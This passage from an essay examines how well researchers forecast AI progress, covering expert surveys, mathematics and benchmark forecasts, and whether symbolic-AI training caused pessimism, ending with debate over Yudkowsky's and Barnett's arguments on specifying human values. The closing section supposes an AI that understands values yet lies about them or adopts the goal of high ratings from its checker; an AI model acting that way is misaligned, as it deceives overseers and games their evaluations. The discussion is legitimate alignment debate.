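| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 (10) | 30% | Not done by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 (30) | 1% | Not done by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 (35) | 5% | Almost certainly feasible by 2026, judging by a similar contest | *hurtling through 2026* |
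| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 (50) | 5% | Major theorems proved by 2026; "autonomously" disputed | Williams |

The verdicts on laundry, running, songs and novels are nearly four years old. Robots and music generators have changed a great deal since, so these rows don't show what machines can do at the end of 2026. Whether a novel becomes a bestseller also depends as much on publishers and buyers as on the writing, and expert readers had already come to like short passages of machine writing by 2025.

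Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts and Levermore disagreed about the word "given" in the Python question, which described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Stein-Perlman thought language models should not count, since they had been trained on large amounts of code, including standard sorting programs. Levermore replied that the condition limited only what the system received with the request, not its training data. For the essay question, Levermore had found a teacher who gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. He later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had met the standard, but it came out too late for his deadline.

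Forecasts about games are hard to score because a task can be feasible without anyone having done it. Levermore thought no machine had beaten the best Angry Birds players mainly because no major laboratory had seriously tried. Some of the researchers' apparent overconfidence about games may therefore be due to a flaw in the scoring.

### How later surveys moved the dates

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran another survey, contacting some of the same people as the 2016 survey. Respondents overall gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as the 2016 forecast of 2061.

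Grace's team repeated the 32 questions in the summer of 2022. The respondents, most of them new, did far worse than their predecessors. In Alexander's scoring, nine tasks arrived earlier than the respondents expected and none later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Machines could already do some of them at the time of the survey. Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 was that machines would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, in the judges' view, met the standards for five more tasks, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

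Alexander suspects the good result of 2016 was partly luck. He thinks many respondents had no worked-out view and gave whatever interval sounded reasonable: about three years for tasks that seemed easy, five to ten for middling ones and fifty for the hardest. If people give the same intervals whenever they are asked, their predicted dates get later each time. The typical predicted date did move three years later between 2016 and 2022. The intervals happened to be about right in 2016, but by 2022 many of the middling tasks were months away or already done.

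The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the expected dates had moved earlier within a year for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The date for an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. When asked instead about automating every occupation, the researchers gave a date of 2116.

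### Forecasts about mathematics

The researchers' worst misjudgement was about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

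The 2025 systems all failed the hardest of the six problems. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem that year and a 20% chance of being able to write a paper for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In July, several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra considered the second forecast "beaten in spirit", although some people doubted that the agents could explain their work well enough to write such a paper.

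Much bigger results followed. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the day after the announcement.

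How badly this reflects on the forecasts depends on their wording. The 2016 question required machines to work "routinely and autonomously" and to choose the theorems themselves. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In 2023 the researchers gave machines an even chance of solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem by 2050, but the question was about machines working without further human input. The proof does not strictly meet the conditions of either question.

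A third forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. One of its 2025 questions, which appears in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. Claude's part in the Riemann proof clearly counts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, for 2040, a quarter of the experts had given a probability of about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less. A forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30% gets 0.49, so the experts differed widely in accuracy even though they had the same evidence.

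### Benchmarks, programming and revenue

The 2022 tournament also asked about scores on three standard tests: competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long passages of text. On all three, models did better than most participants expected. Across the three tests and the olympiad, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

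General pessimism about technology cannot explain this, because the participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 settled questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend.

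The panel made a similar mistake about programming in late 2025, when its experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, within weeks of the survey closing.

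The result was less dramatic than it sounds, because the test set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those that some model could already solve. On a test this small, solving a few more problems can look like years of progress, though the forecast was still too low.

One group did well on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 and the beginning of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of a website called AI Digest, forecast the best scores of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their medians with the results:

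| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

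Two median forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, one of the groups behind the survey, sums this up as "about right on benchmarks". The forecasters did worse on the other questions. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

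These people were not a typical sample of researchers. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less, and half of the whole group expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030. But belief in fast progress does not explain their accuracy, since those who expected human-level AI later than 2030 did about as well on the questions as those who expected it sooner. A one-year forecast is also much easier than a ten-year one, because forecasters can start from a recent score and a visible trend.

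### The panel in 2026

By the spring of 2026, the panel expected slightly more from AI. In 2025 its members had rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares those ratings with new ones from the same people nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

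The experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defined this as affordable AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, although superforecasters had been the more doubtful group in 2022.

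AI almost reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. The panel estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time the task takes a human expert. The best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

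### Which tasks the forecasters misjudged

Between 2016 and 2026, forecasters repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress in language, programming and mathematics. They were most clearly too optimistic about robots and games. Differences in training examples and feedback can explain both kinds of error. Text and code are plentiful, and a computer can check a program or a formal proof. There is no comparable collection of recorded hand movements for folding shirts, and practising on real laundry is slow for a robot. This explanation would have been harder to give in 2016, when nobody had shown how much a model could learn from predicting text.

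Practical jobs with many steps may be another exception to the fast progress. In August 2026 Cotra judged that AI was still nowhere near organising a 100-guest wedding by itself, and was unsure whether it could manage a child's birthday party. Yet AI had progressed much faster in mathematics than the same set of forecasts predicted. Cotra also noted that people choose forecasting tasks partly because they are easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. A list of such tasks may therefore make machines look more generally capable than they are.

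The successes in these lists are also correlated. ChatGPT met five standards at once, so a panel that failed to foresee it would be wrong five times for one reason. The 32 tasks therefore provide less evidence than 32 independent ones would, and a difference of a few hundredths in a Brier score means little.

In the surveys, researchers with experience of learned systems still made large errors about what such systems would soon do. The surveys cannot show whether symbolic researchers would have done worse, because the published medians for the 32 tasks do not separate respondents by field. The time spans also differ, since the famous predictions about translation and stories covered decades, while most of the scored forecasts covered ten years or less. In addition, a group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's answer. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' combined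 forecasts were substantially more accurate than their individual ones, so it would be unfair to compare a group's median with the single opinion of Bar-Hillel or Lenat.

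## Whether training in symbolic AI caused the error

Those surveys do not separate researchers by training, so a comparison has to start from individual forecasts. If symbolic researchers were systematically wrong about what machines could learn, they should have underestimated it more often than they overestimated it, and people with other training should have underestimated it less often.

### Simon, Minsky and Charniak

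The most famous forecasts from symbolic AI were far too optimistic. In a 1958 paper, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 39 years later. Simon wrote in a 1965 book that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 2026 there is still plenty of physical work they cannot do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

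These forecasts are the opposite of what we would expect if the charge were true. Simon and Minsky had seen hand-written programs prove theorems and solve puzzles after a few years of work, and they apparently expected researchers to solve the remaining problems at a similar rate.

The charge might still hold if symbolic researchers started out hopeful and lost faith in machines as they wrote more and more rules. Eugene Charniak, who designed the demons for children's stories, did lose faith in writing knowledge by hand, but he took the trouble with it as a reason to try learning. In the preface to his 1993 textbook on statistical language learning, he wrote that he found it increasingly hard to believe that traditional work on particular language problems would shed light on broader ones, because it never had. In his history of the field, *AI & I*, published in 2024 after his death, he judges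 classical AI almost entirely unsuccessful and treats deep learning as the foundation for future progress.

### Karpathy's photograph

Some of the clearest pessimism came from people who built learned systems. In October 2012, Andrej Karpathy was a graduate student who had first encountered deep learning in Geoffrey Hinton's class at Toronto. His blog post *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) discusses a photograph in which a man weighs himself while President Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses on the scale with one foot. The post lists ten things a viewer has to work out to get the joke, including that some of the people in the picture are reflections, that pressing on a scale raises the reading, and that the man cannot see Obama's foot and will soon be confused. The viewer also has to work out that the people laughing in the background know this.

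Karpathy concluded that AI was "very, very far" from understanding such a scene. He had considered whether far more images, video and text and a better training method would be enough, but he could not see how anyone would gather data about, for example, how a scale works. He thought that machines might need bodies and years of experience in the world. He was therefore judging directly how hard such understanding would be to learn, rather than inferring it from how hard it would be to program by hand.

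Researchers at DeepMind answered much of his question about data ten years later. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) joined a network trained on images to a language model trained on text. They left both unchanged and trained only new layers that connected them. They used 43 million web pages, about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million short captioned videos, none of them annotated for machine learning. With 32 worked examples of a task in its prompt, the system beat the best specially trained systems on six of 16 tests of image and video understanding.

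Part of its knowledge came from text alone. In one experiment with a smaller version, Alayrac and colleagues kept the picture data the same but swapped the language model for one trained on a smaller, less carefully filtered collection of text. The score on picture questions that require outside knowledge fell from 42.1 to 34.4, a drop of 18%, while the score for writing captions fell by only 6%. Text had therefore supplied some of what Karpathy thought a machine might need a body to learn.

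Current models can explain visual jokes of this kind, though this photograph is no longer a fair test because the web is full of explanations of it, including Karpathy's. It is harder to say how wrong he was about timing, because he gave no date and ten years is arguably a long way off. Progress was much faster on the simpler task of naming the main object in a photograph. According to Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, models went from beginner level to better than human between 2012 and 2015. Karpathy supplied the human score by labelling images for the standard test.

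### LeCun's table and a mathematics test

In 2022, Yann LeCun, whose networks had learned to read handwritten digits, argued that a language model could not learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. He said that no text explains this, so a larger model would not learn it either. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI will advance very quickly, lists this claim among the sceptics' failures and reports that GPT-4 reasoned about such situations easily a year later. GPT-4 is an imperfect test of the claim because OpenAI had also trained it on images, but earlier text-only chatbots could answer questions about objects on tables too.

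Some evidence supported LeCun. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) tested how well models trained on text could connect objects, their properties and what people do with them. The models matched people at linking an object to an action, as in eating an apple, because people state that connection openly in writing. They scored about half as high as people at linking actions to properties, such as working out what must be true of a thing if someone can eat it. The paper concluded that the text did not contain the reasoning the models needed. That was a reasonable reading of the results, but like Lenat's and Chomsky's arguments, it generalized from the models of the day to a whole approach.

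Another possible explanation for LeCun's forecast is his own research. In a conversation published as LeCun and Manyika (2026), he says he concentrated on video because he believed a system that could learn from video could learn everything. Learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

Research since 2022 has gone mostly against his claim about text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that had never seen a colour but had learned relations among colour words that match how people see colours. The survey also reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely one, but 13% of the time when it was unlikely. This gives LeCun's side some support, because someone who has understood a code does not need the message to sound natural. Newer reasoning models do much better on these tasks,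 though the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

MATH, a collection of difficult problems from school mathematics competitions, prompted another pessimistic judgement. GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems in 2021. The test's creators wrote that making models larger would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Aschenbrenner reports that the best score reached 50% by mid-2022 and passed 90% by 2024. The creators were partly right about methods, because Google's Minerva reached 50% with extra training on mathematical text and a procedure for choosing among many attempted solutions. But they based their prediction on a trend line, which scores exceeded within a year, and nothing in their reasoning came from rule-writing.

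### Hinton and the outsiders

Hinton, who taught Karpathy, made the opposite mistake. At a Toronto conference in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists, and American training programmes offered a record number of places in 2025. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with rare conditions for which few example images exist.

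The purest example of the reasoning in the charge comes from two economists, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. Their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor* considers a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to take in cars, traffic lights, billboards, trees and perhaps a police officer, and judge which of them matter. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does, and for that reason alone they counted driving among the jobs that computers could not easily take over.

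Their caution suited the evidence of 2004, and they were writing about what was possible "at present". In March of that year, the best vehicle in a US government race for driverless cars covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. People wrote many of these cars' driving rules by hand, so learning alone does not explain the success.

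The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is harder to classify. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human skill does not consist of following rules, so rule-based programs would never capture it. He was right that Simon's forecasts would fail, and his objection to symbolic AI has held up. But it left open whether a machine could acquire a skill in some other way. In later work, he doubted neural networks for a separate reason, which did not concern the labour of programming. He argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a similar body. That argument now looks weak, because language models have no bodies and generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject.

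A third economist, Bryan Caplan, bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his economics exams by 2029. He had never lost a public bet, and GPT-3.5 had just got a D. According to Aschenbrenner, GPT-4 got an A about two months later.

| Training | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | Simon (1958, 1965), Minsky (1967), Lenat on Cyc | Bar-Hillel on translation, Levesque and colleagues on statistical methods |
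| Learned systems | Hinton (2016) | Karpathy (2012), the creators of MATH (2021), LeCun (2022) |
| Neither | | Levy and Murnane (2004), Dreyfus on neural networks, Caplan (2023) |

The famous symbolic forecasts lean towards optimism, and the forecasts by builders of learned systems lean towards pessimism. If training in symbolic AI had caused the error, we would expect the reverse. There are far too few forecasts to show that this pattern holds in general, and the two groups were forecasting different things. Simon and Minsky predicted general intelligence, while the builders of learned systems made forecasts about much narrower tasks, such as interpreting a photograph or passing an exam.

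### Listing the ingredients

Several of the pessimists reasoned the same way even though their training differed. They took a task that people do easily and listed what a person has to know to do it. They saw that machines had almost none of this knowledge, and concluded that machines would not be able to do the task for a long time. Karpathy did this with the photograph, and Levy and Murnane with the left turn. John McCarthy did something similar in 1976 when he divided the task of understanding the robbery of Mr. Hug into four difficult problems.

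Such a list can be accurate and still mislead, because it makes the items look like separate projects. Suppose machines have an even chance of managing each of Karpathy's ten items within ten years. If the ten advances are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If a single method would deliver either all ten or none, the chance is one in two. Training on text and pictures from the web was much closer to the second case, because a model can learn about both mirrors and embarrassment about weight from the same data.

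Hand-coding encourages the habit of listing the knowledge a task requires, because a programmer has to name each piece before writing it. But an economist or a deep-learning student can make the same list, so the habit is not unique to symbolic AI. It also doesn't always lead to pessimism. Lenat, who made longer lists than anyone, thought his team could finish. Hinton's forecast was wrong because he didn't list what radiologists do and treated reading images as their whole job.

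The explanation also does not cover several cases. LeCun argued that certain information was missing from text, the MATH paper extrapolated a trend, and Caplan seems to have judged the next model by the last one. Listing ingredients plausibly caused some of the errors in this record, but not others.

### Scale, standards and reputations

A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone foresaw how much data and computation would become available. *Helping robots see the big picture* quotes LeCun as saying that researchers in the 1980s "just did not have the computers that we needed", and reports him saying that they lacked the data too. In *Oriol Vinyals*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals, who led deep-learning research at DeepMind, discussed whether a machine could replace either person in an interview. He said that three years earlier he would have answered, "we're very far,"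 but that the power of imitating human text on the scale of the internet had changed his mind.

This explains why people with such different training were too pessimistic about the same kinds of task. It does not explain the optimists, and it fits some pessimists only loosely. LeCun allowed for a language model of any size, and "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" explicitly considered larger models. In both cases, the pessimism came from doubt about what scale could achieve, not from a failure to imagine it.

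Some of the disputed forecasts depend on what counts as understanding. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a reply to critics of language models, accepts that a model trained only on text could not recognise a real bear or carry out an instruction in the physical world, but argues that it could still master language about as well as a person. Whether the critics were right therefore depends on which of these abilities understanding requires. This question doesn't affect forecasts that specify a behavioural test, such as an economics exam.

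Reputations and money may also have influenced forecasts. Simon and Minsky led laboratories that depended on grants, which gave them a reason to promise a great deal. LeCun has spent years working on an alternative to language models that learns from video, and he said in a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that scaling up language models is "just not going to" produce human-level AI. Vox names him and Gary Marcus, who otherwise rarely agree, as the most prominent doubters of scaling, and each has his own approach to defend. Such interests may affect how confidently people speak, but they are a poor guide to who is wrong. Hinton had as much at stake in deep learning as LeCun and erred in the opposite direction, and Karpathy had nothing obvious to gain from being pessimistic about his own field.

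### What polls of whole groups show

Polls avoid the problem of choosing famous names. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in 1972, when symbolic AI dominated the field. Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Of the answers in his graph, 29% were for 20 years or less, 31% for 50 years and 40% for more than 50 years. The first group was too optimistic, while the second expected such a computer in about 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. The field as a whole does not seem to have shared an error in either direction.

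Opinion was more pessimistic in July 2006 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding. Of 123 people who voted on when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never. By then, statistical methods had been standard in speech and language for over a decade. But the audience was mixed, and "every aspect" may have made some voters think of consciousness.

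The nearest thing to a direct test is Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. They asked 170 people which approaches would contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then when such a machine would exist. Neural networks were chosen by 39.6% and logic-based systems by 21.3%. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave. The median date for an even chance of such a machine existing was between 2040 and 2050 in all four groups, which ranged from philosophers of AI to the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

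If years of writing rules made people pessimistic about machines in general, the survey should have shown some trace of it. But the test is weak, because respondents could tick several approaches, and someone trained in logic may have ticked neural networks by 2012. The paper also gives no figures for the correlations. And we can't infer much from someone's predicted date for human-level AI about whether they think a machine can learn to use a pronoun.

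### Moravec's paradox and the selection objection

Hans Moravec proposed the best-known general rule about what is hard for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for up to a billion years, so people do these things superbly and without noticing. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seems difficult only because people are not yet good at it.

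In January 2026, Narayanan replied in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had tested this rule. A test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers look at only some kinds of task. Measuring the brightness of a picture and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both, so nobody discusses them. Predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts is hard for both, and there is little progress to report. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, which fit the paradox automatically.

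The effect can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks on which human and machine difficulty are unrelated, with 250 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard. People discuss all 500 tasks on which humans and machines differ, but only 50 of the other 500. Then 91% of the 550 tasks they discuss fit the paradox, even though how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines.

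Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary story. Abstract reasoning may depend on the older abilities, rather than being a separate skill that a machine can acquire without them. The programs Moravec admired for their reasoning planned how to stack blocks and failed outside such simplified settings. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed the field around 2012. The main ideas behind that advance already existed when Moravec's book came out. The eye's long evolution may suggest that vision is hard to design by hand, but it does not show how many labelled photographs a network needs.

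The same objection applies to the charge against symbolic researchers. A forecast that machines would never translate is a good story once they do. Few people retell McCarthy's judgement that AI was not close to understanding a news report, which stayed true for decades, or Bar-Hillel's sound advice to have people correct machine translations. If a share *w* of all forecasts is wrong, and people quote wrong forecasts *k* times as often as right ones, the share of wrong forecasts among those quoted is

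*kw* / (*kw* + 1 − *w*).

If 20% of a group's forecasts are wrong and the wrong ones are quoted ten times as often as the right ones, wrong forecasts make up 2 / 2.8, or 71%, of those quoted. A group with a respectable record would then look bad at forecasting. Lists by advocates are especially prone to this bias. Aschenbrenner collects sceptics' failed forecasts to support the advice never to bet against deep learning, and a sceptic could compile a similar list of failed forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Hinton.

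Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy reviewed the history of AI forecasting in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He found that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known forecasts of that period were. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the coming decades. Excitement about expert systems in the 1980s was mainly about commercial uses. He examined a widely used collection of forecasts and found that about half came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. There are therefore few long-range forecasts to score, optimistic or pessimistic, from much of the period when symbolic AI dominated.

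Selecting failed predictions makes every group of researchers look bad, but it creates a false difference between groups only if one group's failures are selected more often. That is likely here, because symbolic researchers' failures illustrate a popular story about learning's victory, while a deep-learning researcher's pessimistic remark doesn't fit any particular story. Symbolic researchers' forecasts have also had more time to fail.

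### Moravec as a forecaster

Moravec based his forecasts on a different method from his paradox. He estimated that the retina does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second, then multiplied by 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain. Extending the historical fall in the price of computing, he predicted that a machine of that speed would cost $1,000 around 2030, and he expected human-level AI by about 2040. A graphics card that could do ten trillion calculations a second cost roughly $700 by 2017.

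This approach needs no list of what a task involves, so it avoids the problem of adding up ingredients, but it doesn't indicate which tasks machines will learn first. Moravec expected robots to pass through stages comparable to a lizard, a mouse and a monkey before reaching a human level. Instead, language models learned to write and program while robots remained clumsy. Gwern's questions for Moravec include which parts of the forecast were right and which were right only by accident, and one success is not enough to answer that. Moravec may also have become famous as a forecaster for the same reason that others became famous for failed forecasts.

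Moravec's career counts against a strong effect of training. He worked at McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, a center of symbolic AI, through the 1970s and received his doctorate from the university in 1980. McCarthy believed that existing computers were roughly powerful enough and that progress depended on new ideas, but Moravec left the laboratory convinced that it depended on faster machines.

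### How strong the causal claim is

On this evidence, training in symbolic AI was neither necessary nor sufficient for the error. Economists and deep-learning researchers made it without that training, while Simon, Minsky and Lenat had the training and erred towards optimism. "Systematically" is therefore too strong a word. Years of hand-coding may still have made people somewhat more likely to judge a task by its list of parts, but the record is compatible with either a modest effect of that kind or none.

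Better data could decide between them. Researchers could go through decades of conference papers and collect every statement that a task was near, far off or impossible, whether or not it became famous. Readers who did not know the author's training would record the task, the standard of success, any date and the reason given. The researchers would then compare people who judged the same task in the same years, so that the general pace of progress did not distort the comparison. If 70% of the symbolic researchers' errors were too pessimistic and 50% of everyone else's were, a study would need about 90 independent errors from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table above has only five entries for symbolic AI and four for learned systems.

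An experiment could be a quicker way to test how the habit of listing ingredients affects predictions. Müller and Bostrom deliberately had every respondent think about what human-level AI would involve before giving a date. If they had done this with only a random half, comparing the two groups would have shown whether thinking about the parts makes people predict a later date. The same design would work today with forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, using forecasters with and without experience of writing rules.

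## Whether the same mistake was made about human values

The habit of listing everything a task involves also shaped an argument in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI from causing harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2007 that human values are too complex to capture in a short instruction to a machine. Some readers took this as a prediction that machines would struggle to understand what people want. Language models now answer everyday moral questions sensibly, so on that reading the prediction failed. Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they predicted it would be hard to make a machine pursue human values, however well it understood them.

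### Yudkowsky's burning building

In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that makes whatever you specify more likely to happen. The device doesn't accept English, so you identify her from a photograph and specify that she should get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you add a condition against explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

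Every new condition leaves another loophole, because you care about many things besides where she is. You want her uninjured and not traumatised, and you would let the family dog die to save her but would rather not. Yudkowsky compares adding conditions to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering each sum separately. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

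This is a strong case against writing values down by hand, and the patches resemble the endless exceptions to rules about pronouns. But it does not show that values are hard to learn. Yudkowsky wrote that a full description of a person's judgements would be finite, though not small. The formula for the number of training examples implies that a long description does not by itself make a skill impossible to learn.

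### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) uses the abilities of GPT-4 to criticise Yudkowsky and two of his MIRI colleagues, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. The argument has five steps:

1. To build a safe machine, people need a way to specify which outcomes are good. MIRI called this the value identification problem.
2. MIRI's writers expected this to be hard, mainly because human values are complex.
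3. GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good almost as reliably as an average person can, and it generally does what users mean rather than what they literally say.
4. So developers are close to having a usable specification of human values, and this part of the problem was easier than MIRI expected.
5. MIRI's writers should therefore be more optimistic about alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue what people intend, even if other parts of it remain hard.

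Barnett says MIRI never predicted that AI would fail to understand human values. A machine could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent. He argues instead that people can now ask a machine what is good and get a useful answer.

For the second step, Barnett cites the burning building and a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". He also cites a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about.

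### Predicting what people want and preferring it

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) to predict what people approve of. He distinguishes what a system predicts from what it prefers, and says the complexity of values matters because designers have to get something complicated into the system's preferences. Soares has said that most of the problem is directing a powerful AI at any chosen goal, rather than choosing the goal.

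One defender of MIRI objected to Barnett's fourth step with the example of a very short program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program gives a machine access to human judgement, yet nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. Critics replied that a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and would not know the context of its decisions, whereas the AI could have a language model built in and consult it at every step. A language model is therefore much more useful than a phone call, but the rest of the AI might still not act on its answers.

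Another participant in the discussion asked how much information it takes to specify a goal in a system that already has a detailed model of the world. Suppose human values take a million bits to specify from scratch, but only 20 bits in a system that already understands them. This seems to help Barnett, but the same knowledge also makes other goals easier to specify, such as getting a high rating from whoever is checking. If that goal takes 15 bits, and each additional bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, training is 2^5, or 32, times as likely to produce the goal of getting a high rating as it is to produce human values. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure how many bits a goal takes in a real system. But they illustrate how better understanding could make the right goal easier to specify without giving it any advantage over the wrong ones.

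### What the original texts support

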